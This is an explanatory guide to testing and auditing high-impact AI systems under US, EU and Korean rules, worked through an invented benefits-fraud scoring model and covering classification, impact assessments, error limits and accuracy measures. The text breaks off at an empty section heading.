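# Evaluating high-impact AI systems: test methods, legal requirements and what auditors can verify

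## What high-impact AI systems are and who must show that they are safe

A high-impact AI system is one whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Examples include software that scores job applicants, estimates whether a borrower will repay, ranks patients by urgency, or selects benefit claims for investigation. The United States, the European Union and South Korea have special rules for these systems, but the rules differ on which systems they cover and who must produce evidence that a system is fit to use.

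That evidence is needed because AI systems make decisions at scale. A caseworker who misreads a rule may mishandle a few dozen files before a supervisor or an appeal catches the mistake, but a model repeats it on every similar file and can process thousands in a day. Watching the model work doesn't reveal its error rate, because a wrong refusal looks just like a right one until someone reopens the case. Unless someone has measured the error rate beforehand, on cases with known answers, the model is in effect being tested on the people affected by its first few thousand decisions.

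The example used throughout, including its figures, is invented. A benefits agency receives more applications than its staff can investigate, so it buys a model from a software company. The model scores each application for the likelihood that it contains a serious error, whether accidental or fraudulent, and flags those with the highest scores. A caseworker investigates each flagged application, and the agency delays payment until the investigation ends. This kind of use is ordinary. In *사회보장 영역 인공지능 기술 적용의 순기능 및 위험성에 대한 검토*, a Korean review of AI in social security, Kim Ki-tae found nine areas of use in Korea and abroad, including eligibility checks, benefit calculation and the detection of improper claims.

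### Three legal definitions

The American definition comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the director of the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025. Under the memorandum, a system is high-impact if an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action whose effect is binding, material, legal or otherwise significant. The effect may be on civil rights or privacy, on access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services, on health and safety, on critical infrastructure, or on strategic assets.

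High-impact uses are hard to identify mainly because the memorandum does not define "principal basis". A use can qualify with or without human oversight, but a model that is part of a sensitive process can fall outside the definition if officials decide mainly on other grounds. To limit disputes, Vought listed fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on continued eligibility for benefits and the detection of fraudulent use of government services. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong for a particular system must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

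A federal agency running the invented model might try this, arguing that the caseworker, not the score, decides who gets paid. That argument looks weak because the flag is the main reason for opening an investigation, and an investigation that delays a family's income is itself an action with a significant effect.

The American definition of AI covers even the simplest statistical model but excludes a points table that officials wrote by hand, even if the table delays just as many payments. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies' own use of AI, so it places no duties on a bank or an employer.

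The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "high-risk" and starts from a system's purpose rather than how much weight anyone gives its output. Under the classification rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside body's approval before sale. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

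The invented model clearly falls under essential services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a collection of worked examples, describes almost the same tool, which flags benefit applications that show signs of irregularity or fraud for a human case handler to review. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk even though a person makes the decision, because the flag determines who faces extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. By contrast, software that only translates an application falls under an exception for narrow procedural tasks. These readings could still change, because the Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, which leaves time for changes.

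South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines an AI system as high-impact if it is used in one of the areas the Act lists and has "the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights". This wording comes from the English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The listed areas include energy supply, drinking water, job and loan assessments, and decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service.

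The benefits model seems to qualify under that wording, but official guidance may exclude it. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) analyses the guidelines of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act. Under these guidelines, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, but it is more likely to be high-impact if the review is largely a formality. Human review is one of several factors, and in some sectors it is not considered. The government has also described the category more narrowly. When the Act took effect, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported the official position that high-impact AI means fully automated systems and that no domestic service qualified at the time.

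Those two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a system whose decisions a person rubber-stamps is not fully automated. Korean practitioners have noticed the uncertainty. At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won discussed staff who consult an AI score when they assess a job applicant or a loan. Someone then has to establish how much the score affected the result, and Kang wanted clearer criteria for when such a system counts as high-impact (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The list of areas may also change. One of nine amendment bills described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) would add AI that strongly influences job placement, work allocation and personnel management.

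Whether the Korean rules cover the benefits model depends heavily on what caseworkers do with its flags. The model may fall outside the rules if caseworkers open each file and form their own view, but it is probably covered if they stop payments because the score is high. Their diligence matters much less under the American and European definitions. An agency that relies on human review to stay outside the Korean rules needs evidence of how its staff use the flags.

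### Who has to produce the evidence

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definitions of both terms. In the example, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency had instead hired a contractor to build the model and then run it under its own name, the agency would be both, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supply "for own use".

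Korean law is less clear on this point. Its duties apply to businesses that provide AI or products and services that use it. Kang gave the example of a bank that builds a loan-screening model and uses it only internally. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is neither a developer nor a user of AI under the Act. Applicants might then never learn that a model had screened them, which would make the result hard to contest. Kim Dong-won reported that Kang wanted the law to rule out this argument.

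The burden of proof also falls on different parties. The EU puts most of it on the provider, as Eichen notes, while Korea divides it between the developer and the business that uses the AI, according to the stage of the system's life that each controls. The American memorandum puts it on the agency, which is in effect the deployer. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code, model or data must still test the system, either by querying it and observing the outputs or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The second method is weaker because the agency has to trust the vendor to run the test properly.

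A regulator is a public authority that enforces the rules. In the EU, the regulators are national market surveillance authorities and, for some systems, the Commission's AI Office. M-25-21 has no comparable outside regulator. Each agency's chief AI officer oversees its compliance, and the budget office can ask for the records.

An auditor is a person or body that checks claims about a system against evidence and is independent of those who built it. Auditors differ in how independent they are. M-25-21 requires a reviewer who took no part in development, but that reviewer works for the agency that wants to use the system. In the EU, a notified body (an organisation officially authorised to check whether products comply with the law) is separate from both the provider and the deployer. The EU has also given its AI Office the power to appoint external auditors for the systems it supervises.

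### Kinds of check

Vendors and officials often use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably, so a buyer who hears that a model "has passed an assessment" may learn very little. Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any systematic attempt to find out how well a system does its job and what harm it may cause.

A test measures how the system behaves under stated conditions, for example by running the benefits model on old applications and counting its mistakes. A process check is an inspection of documents, procedures and responsibilities. For example, an inspector might confirm that the agency has put someone in charge of complaints about the model, and could do so without running the model.

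Before using a system, an organisation completes an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the system's purpose, likely harms and safeguards. Under M-25-21, the assessment must include the independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product, the provider or an outside body carries it out. An audit is an independent check of someone else's claims and may use tests, process checks or both.

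The most important distinction is between a test and a process check. An agency can keep complete, orderly files on a model that flags the wrong people, and a process check alone would not reveal those errors. A good test result also has a limit, since it does not show that anyone will notice when the model gets worse.

### The benefits model in numbers

Suppose the company tests the model on 10,000 past applications that staff had investigated in full, so the testers know the correct answer for each one. Evaluators call these answers the ground truth. Of the 10,000 applications, 500 contain a serious error. The model flags 1,000 applications, and 350 of them contain a serious error.

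A yes-or-no prediction can turn out in four ways. It can be a correct flag (a true positive), a false alarm (a false positive), a miss (a false negative) or a correct pass (a true negative). Subtraction gives the numbers not already stated:

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 true positives | 650 false positives | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 150 false negatives | 8,850 true negatives | 9,000 |
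| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system finds. Here, the system flags 350 of the 500 applications that contain a serious error, or 70%, and misses the other 150. A missed error can leave the applicant in debt if an overpayment comes to light two years later.

The false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags. Here it is 650 / 9,500, or 6.8%. Someone whose application is in order has a roughly one in fifteen chance of a needless investigation and a late payment.

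Precision is the share of flagged applications that contain a serious error, which here is 350 of 1,000, or 35%. This figure matters to a person who has just learned that they are under investigation and to the caseworker who opens the file. A caseworker who treated every flag as proof of a serious error would be wrong about twice as often as right, because 65 of every 100 flagged applications contain none. The model is still useful to the agency, because 1,000 applications picked at random would contain only about 50 serious errors.

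The false-positive rate of 6.8% and the 65% share of mistaken flags describe the same 650 people. The first is a percentage of all applications without a serious error, and the second is a percentage of all flags. Applications without a serious error outnumber the rest by nineteen to one, so even this low false-positive rate produces more mistaken flags than correct ones. A vendor will be tempted to quote only the 6.8% because it sounds more reassuring, so anyone given a single percentage for a system like this should ask what it is a percentage of.

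In daily use, the agency would investigate only the flagged applications, so it would learn only the top row of the table, which is enough to calculate the precision. It could not calculate the sensitivity or the false-positive rate, because it would not know how many of the 9,000 unflagged applications contained an error. The test could supply both only because staff had investigated all 10,000 applications before the model scored them.

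## Deciding whether the rules apply and what could go wrong

Before testing a system, an organisation has to decide whether the rules for high-impact systems apply to it, because a system that nobody classifies as high-impact may never be given the required tests. The organisation also has to work out how the system could harm people, so that testers know which errors to count and how many are too many.

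### Classifying the system

The American list in Vought's memorandum names fifteen uses of AI that are presumed to be high-impact. The entry on government services alone ranges from loan applications to the identity checks that control access to online benefit systems. But the presumption applies only to AI that already "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", so an official must decide what that undefined phrase means before applying the list.

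If the agency in the example concludes that its model is not high-impact, the chief AI officer receives the written reasons, adds the determination to a central record, and can reverse it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination and its justification. Publication is the main outside check, because everyone who approves the determination works for the agency that wants to use the system.

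An agency can also avoid some of the requirements for a system it accepts is high-impact. The chief AI officer may waive a requirement after a written risk assessment, if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them. A six-week trial in one benefits office might qualify, but people should be able to opt out where possible. An opt-out would make a trial of fraud detection less useful, because people committing fraud would be the most likely to leave.

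In the EU, the provider classifies its own system before selling it, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities. The classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its sales examples promote them. The Commission would also assess a product split into harmless-looking modules as one system if the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about someone. The agency could take on the provider's duties if it bought a general tool for spotting odd records and used it on benefit claims.

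Article 6 of the AI Act does contain an exemption for systems that have a listed use but pose no significant risk. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
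- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The company's benefits model uses an applicant's personal data to score the likelihood of error or fraud. That is profiling, so the model cannot be exempted even if the company argues that it only does preparatory work for a caseworker. The Commission also says that a provider cannot exempt a system just by adding a requirement for human involvement. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

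These guidelines were not final as of late November 2026. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but market surveillance authorities are likely to use it as their starting point.

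South Korean businesses also classify their own systems, but they can ask the government whether a system counts as high-impact. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's account of the September 2025 draft rules, a business first compares its system with the ministry's criteria and examples for the sector. If it is still unsure, it sends the ministry a request on a standard form, and the ministry may consult an expert committee before replying. If there is a dispute, the courts make the final decision.

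Asking the ministry to confirm the benefits model's status seems worthwhile, because that status in Korea depends on how caseworkers use the model's flags. But the reply would be only as reliable as the request's description of that use. If caseworkers read every file when the request is made but approve flags automatically a year later, the ministry will have confirmed the model's status based on a practice that has since ended.

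### How discretion over scope can defeat a rule

New York City's bias audit law leaves employers to decide for themselves whether it covers them. Since July 2023, employers that use automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly independent bias audit and notify applicants. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and outsiders cannot see how either employer weighs the output.

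In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured what the public could learn under this law. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of 511, most of which had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students had found, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

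Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The data cannot show that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because a missing audit report has several possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may not know about the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers to keep private. It may also have published the report where the students did not find it, or sent the notice to applicants by email. Only some of these would be violations, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a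 lack of evidence of compliance does not show non-compliance because outsiders cannot tell whether the rule applied. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The same discretion may skew the published audits towards good results. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, and American employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per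 day and depends on someone complaining. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers withheld bad results, although they knew of one that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began.

The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Better sampling would change the percentages, but even a complete search of public websites would not show whether an employer without a report was using a covered tool.

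The remedy is to require a record whenever an organization decides that the rules don't apply to its system. American agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and summaries of their determinations, so outsiders can at least see many of the systems and ask why one left the high-impact category. The EU's register of exempted systems should help in the same way. Korea's confirmation procedure is voluntary, so a company that quietly decides its system is not high-impact may leave outsiders in much the same position as the Cornell students.

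### What an impact assessment must contain

Once the agency accepts that the rules apply, it must complete an impact assessment before it uses the system and update the assessment afterwards. Vought requires the assessment to include seven kinds of content. The right-hand column shows how the agency could apply each requirement to the benefits model.

| Required content | For the benefits model |
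|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process | Serious errors found per 100 investigations, with the model and without it |
| Quality and suitability of the data and the model | Whether past investigations covered all kinds of applicants or mainly those whom staff already suspected |
| Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using AI and of not using it | Needless investigations and late payments, set against overpayments that nobody notices |
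| Schedule and procedure for reassessment | A yearly review, and another after any major change to the model |
| Costs and savings | Licence fees and staff time, less the money recovered |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who took no part in development |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the official who accepts the risk |

The comparison with the existing process is easy to skip, but it is probably the most important safeguard against a misleading assessment. Staff who choose files by hand also investigate some people for no good reason. An agency that has never measured how often this happens cannot tell whether the model is an improvement.

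The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, under Article 27 of the AI Act, is also the deployer's job. It applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It also explains how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Then it notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Unlike Vought, the EU requires this notification but not a cost analysis or a comparison with the existing process.

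Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Officials' answers about the decision, the people affected and the data produce a raw risk score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Another set of questions covers safeguards, such as consultation and data checks. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result puts the system in one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%, and each level has its own duties.

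The score makes systems easy to compare and determines whether a person must make the final decision. This is required at Levels III and IV, but at Levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement. The boundaries therefore give whoever answers the questions an incentive to answer favourably. For example, a benefits system with a raw score of 56% would start at Level III, and the deduction for safeguards would move it to Level II. Most of the safeguard questions are about whether a procedure exists, so documenting procedures could be enough to remove the requirement for a human decision, even if no one has measured an error rate.

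None of these assessments establishes how many needless investigations are too many. Vought comes closest by requiring a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but lets the agency decide what level is appropriate.

### The draft European standard on risk

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard also known as prEN 18228, sets out a procedure for making that decision. It went out for comment in May 2026. It is written mainly for providers, and its approach comes from product safety. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which can be to health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover risks to the organisation itself, such as bad publicity.

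The draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels. The provider analyses the risks, compares them with its criteria, tests the system and reduces the risks that are too high. It then judges the remaining risks, both individually and for the system as a whole. It keeps the records in a risk management file and continues to collect information after the system is on the market.

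Following the draft brings no legal advantage yet. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, but only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, was out by then, and the others were still in development.

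### A hazard analysis, step by step

A hazard analysis traces how something that goes wrong in a system could harm a person. The method below, one of several, follows the product-safety approach that the draft standard relies on. All its figures are invented.

The analysts start by writing down the system's purpose and its foreseeable misuses. The benefits model is for choosing which applications to investigate. A busy caseworker might misuse it by treating a high score as proof and refusing the claim.

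They then list the hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and trace each one through the events that would expose someone to it. Caseworkers and former applicants should take part because they know things the developers don't, such as how long an investigation really takes.

| Hazard | How it reaches the applicant | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags an application without a serious error | The agency holds back payment during the investigation | Rent arrears, debt, distress |
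| The model misses a serious error | The agency overpays for two years and then demands the money back | A large debt |
| A caseworker treats the score as proof | The agency refuses the claim without checking the documents | An eligible person loses the benefit |

The next step is to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. For the first row, suppose the agency receives 60,000 applications a year, of which 57,000 contain no serious error. The 6.8% false-positive rate in the company's test would then mean about 3,900 needless investigations a year. If the agency's records show that one in ten households falls behind on rent when a payment is late, about 390 households a year would fall into arrears because of a mistaken flag.

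The analysts compare this estimate with the limit of acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, they look for ways to reduce it, starting with changes that remove the harm at its source. For example, the agency could keep paying people while it investigates them. The analysts consider safeguards next, such as a second check of each flag, and leave warnings and training until last because these work only if busy people remember them. After each change, they repeat the estimate and check that the change has not created a new hazard. Continued payments, for example, may increase the debt of applicants who turn out not to qualify.

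### Turning a worry into a limit

In many impact assessments, the first row of that table would read "honest applicants may be investigated". No test can confirm or refute that sentence, because it contains no number and testers cannot observe honesty. An honest person who misreads a form may still submit an application with a serious error, and the agency has good reason to look into it. The agency can establish from past investigations whether an application contained a serious error, so it needs to measure the false-positive rate.

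The limit on that rate can come from the harm. Suppose the agency decides that mistaken flags may push no more than 300 households a year into rent arrears. The number of households harmed is the number of applications without a serious error, multiplied by the false-positive rate and by the share of late payments that lead to arrears. The highest acceptable rate is therefore:

300 / (57,000 × 0.10) = 5.3%

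The agency rounds this down to 5%, which lets it write a requirement that a tester can check. When tested on past applications that staff investigated in full, at the cut-off score the agency will use, the model must flag no more than 5% of those without a serious error. The model flags 6.8%, so it fails.

The agency also needs to set a minimum sensitivity, say 60%, because a model that never flags anyone would meet any limit on false positives. The company could then try a higher cut-off score. If the model flagged 700 of the 10,000 test applications instead of 1,000, and 310 of those 700 contained a serious error, the false-positive rate would fall to 390 / 9,500, or 4.1%, and the sensitivity would fall from 70% to 62%. The model would meet both limits but would miss 40 more serious errors in every 10,000 applications.

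The 5% limit also depends on how the agency treats people whom the model flags. If the agency kept paying them during the investigation and this cut the share in arrears from 10% to 2%, the original 3,900 needless investigations would harm 78 households, far below the ceiling of 300. The agency might then defend a looser limit, although an investigation is intrusive even when payments continue. It should make that argument before it sees the test results, because if it loosens the limit after a failed test, it will find it hard to persuade anyone that it based the new limit on the expected harm rather than on the model's score.

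### Who may set the limit

Choosing the figure of 300 households means deciding how much harm to applicants is worth accepting in return for finding more errors. That decision can't be calculated, and the people who do the calculations have no special authority to make it.

Under the draft European standard, the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk. That makes sense for a toaster, but the benefits company does not know how long investigations take or what a late payment does to a family in that city, and it profits if its model passes. The company can use its criteria to describe what the product achieves, but meeting them does not show that the agency's use of it is acceptable.

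Vought gives the decision to a named official who signs for the risk, and tells agencies to assign that responsibility at the lowest appropriate level, ideally to someone accountable for the programme's results. This makes a person accountable rather than a committee. In the example, however, the manager responsible for recovering overpayments has a reason to tolerate false alarms. The head of the agency or the minister should probably set a limit that affects tens of thousands of claimants, after public consultation, and the legislature can always set a stricter one. The tester should not choose the limit, because the tester's job is to report whether the model meets it.

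Officials cannot use an error limit to make unlawful treatment lawful. If the law entitles people to payment within 30 days, a false-positive rate of 5% does not excuse the agency for missing the deadline. An acceptable average error rate does not excuse discrimination either, and can easily hide it.

### Signs of an assessment written only for the file

An agency can fill in every heading of an assessment without learning anything from it. The easiest clue is often the date. If the agency signed the assessment after buying the system and training its staff, the assessment probably had very little influence. A reader can also ask what the agency changed because of the assessment, such as a cut-off score or a rule on payments. If nobody can name a change, either the plan had no problems or the assessment was never meant to find them.

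The wording of an assessment can also give clues. It may give figures for the benefits but describe the harms only vaguely, so that the model "will save 4 million a year" but "could cause some inconvenience". It may lower risks from "high" to "low" because of "human oversight", with no evidence of what the humans do. Most of the harms it lists may be to the agency itself, such as lawsuits and newspaper stories. Whole paragraphs may match the vendor's brochure or apply equally well to any other system.

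The most telling gap in an assessment is the lack of any result that would stop the project. If an assessment of the benefits model says only that the agency will "monitor false positives", the agency could keep using the model whether the false positive rate is 2% or 40%. If it says the agency will not use the model when the rate is above 5%, and names the official who must switch it off, the tester has a specific commitment to check.

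## Measuring accuracy on realistic cases

A tester checks the benefits model against the agency's 5% limit on false positives by running it on applications for which staff have already established the correct answer and counting the mistakes. The result can mislead if the applications are unlike those the agency receives or if some of the staff's answers are wrong.

### Choosing the cases

The best source of test cases is a random sample of all the applications the agency received over a recent period, including incomplete forms and bad scans. A model is probably more likely to fail on these messy files, so leaving them out makes it look more accurate than it is. Testers may want to drop them because they take longest to check.

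To measure precision, the share of test cases with a serious error also has to match real use. Suppose the company had tested the model on 5,000 applications with a serious error and 5,000 without. At the same sensitivity (70%) and false-positive rate (6.8%), the model would have flagged 3,500 applications with an error and 342 without, so 91% of its flags would have been correct. In the original test, where only 5% of applications contained a serious error, 35% of its flags were correct. A balanced sample can measure sensitivity with fewer cases because more of them contain errors, but the tester then has to recalculate precision for the agency's actual caseload.

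The test cases must not appear in the company's training data, because a model can do well on familiar files without having learned anything that helps with new ones. Dividing the files at random does not always prevent this, because a household that applies every year could have one application in the training data and a nearly identical one in the test. It is safer to keep each household's applications in the same set and to test on a later period than the training data covers. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, used a later period to test a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained it on hospital visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from March to August 2024.

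Developers usually test a model on people from the population they built it for, which is called internal validation. External validation uses people from a different place, period or setting. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider performance measurement most important in external validation. For the agency, external validation means testing the model on its own applications, since the company may have built it on data from another city's claimants.

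### Establishing the correct answers

The agency needs a written definition of a serious error before anyone can count them, such as any mistake that changes the payment by more than a stated amount. Two investigators should then judge each test file separately, and a third should settle disagreements. None of them should see the model's score, because they might look harder at high-scoring files and find more errors there, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. The tester should also report how often the first two investigators disagreed. If they disagreed on one file in ten, a small difference between two models' results is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

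The same model can get a different accuracy result when the definition of the condition changes. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. They counted 5,832 cases under the definition most common in research, but only 2,366 under the one American hospitals use for quality reporting. Before comparing two vendors' figures, a hospital needs to know which definition each vendor used.

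Even popular tests can have bad answer keys. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models, and three experts reviewed each problem before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. The share in the whole set is presumably lower, because the engineers looked only at problems the model had trouble solving.

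### Measures that fit the harm

The benefits model gives the right answer on 9,200 of the 10,000 test applications, an overall accuracy of 92%. A program that never flagged anyone would be right on 9,500, or 95%, but would find no errors. When a condition is rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects the many people who don't have it.

The hazard analysis is a better guide because each hazard needs its own measure: the false-positive rate for needless investigations, sensitivity for missed errors, and precision for the risk that caseworkers treat a flag as proof. Any of these averages can hide a much higher error rate for one group, so differences between groups need a separate test.

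Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They checked whether a model with the correct probabilities would get the best expected score on each measure, and whether the measure either leaves out the consequences of errors entirely or accounts for them properly. Only the F1 score, a widely used type of average of precision and sensitivity, failed both checks.

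### Calibration and the cut-off score

The benefits model produces a score, and the agency chooses the cut-off above which it investigates. A tester can examine the scores before the agency picks a cut-off. One property to check is discrimination, which in statistics means how well the scores separate applications with a serious error from those without, and does not refer to unfair treatment. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen application with a serious error than to a randomly chosen one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

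A model can rank cases well and still give misleading probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who relied on the new numbers would advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and what actually happens. To check it, the tester groups applications with similar scores. If the model gives 400 applications a probability of about 30%, roughly 120 of them should contain a serious error. If only 60 do, the model overstates the risk by a factor of two for that group. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes four levels of calibration:

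- mean: the average prediction matches the average outcome;
- weak: the predictions are also neither too high or low overall, nor too extreme or too timid;
- moderate: among cases with the same predicted risk, the observed rate equals that risk;
- strong: the match holds for every combination of characteristics.

A vendor that claims "good calibration" may have checked only the mean. In the example, a model that gave every application a 5% probability would pass that check but be useless for choosing whom to investigate. The group-by-group comparison tests for moderate calibration, which is a more sensible requirement.

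If the probabilities are calibrated, the agency can derive the cut-off from how it weighs needless investigations against missed errors. If it would accept up to *k* needless investigations to find one more serious error, it should investigate every application whose probability of such an error is at least 1 / (1 + *k*). Accepting up to four gives a cut-off of 20%. A common cut-off for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. Clinicians in different countries proposed cut-offs from 5% to 40%, so people can trust the same probabilities and still disagree about when to act on them.

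The same reasoning helps to compare the two cut-offs from the earlier test. The lower one finds 40 more serious errors (350 against 310) but causes 260 more needless investigations (650 against 390), or 6.5 for each extra error found. An agency that would accept at most four should choose the higher cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which subtracts the false positives, weighted by their relative harm, from the true positives. For this agency the weight is one quarter, so the higher cut-off scores 310 − 390 / 4 = 212.5 per 10,000 applications and the lower one scores 350 − 650 / 4 = 187.5.

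Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixed minimums such as "at least 90% sensitivity". The cut-off needed to reach such a minimum depends on how common the condition is and how well the model works, so it could imply a trade-off that nobody would accept. The same objection applies to the agency's 60% minimum, which is still useful for ruling out a model that finds almost nothing. The agency should also calculate how many needless investigations it is accepting for each extra error the model finds.

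A language model's recommendation can mix an estimate of risk with a judgment about how much risk to accept. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, researchers asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They repeated the request for a recommendation, varying how serious they said a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral would be. A tester who asks only for the recommendation cannot tell whether a bad answer comes from a poor estimate or from a weighting of errors that nobody at the hospital chose.

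### How precise the result is

Another random sample of 10,000 applications would give slightly different figures. A confidence interval expresses how much of the result could be due to the luck of the draw. For a proportion, the usual 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the measured proportion and *n* is the number of cases behind it. For sensitivity, *n* is the 500 applications with a serious error, because the other 9,500 play no part in the calculation. The model found 350 of the 500, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 0.04. Its sensitivity is 70%, plus or minus 4 points. If testers repeated the exercise many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value.

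If the sample had contained only 50 serious errors and the model had found 35 of them, the sensitivity would still be 70%, but the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Halving that margin requires four times as many serious errors. Finding them takes a lot of work when they are rare, because staff must investigate about 20 applications to find each one.

The interval can also affect whether a model passes. At the higher cut-off, the model found 62% of serious errors, just above the agency's 60% minimum. The interval runs from about 58% to 66%, so the true sensitivity could well be below the minimum. The agency should decide before the test whether the estimate or the whole interval has to meet the minimum. If it requires the whole interval to do so and the true sensitivity is 62%, the test would need about 2,300 applications with a serious error instead of 500. The false-positive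 rate, at 4.1% plus or minus 0.4 points, is clearly under the 5% limit.

These intervals cover only chance. A huge test on the wrong kind of application produces a very narrow interval around a misleading figure.

### When nobody knows the correct answer

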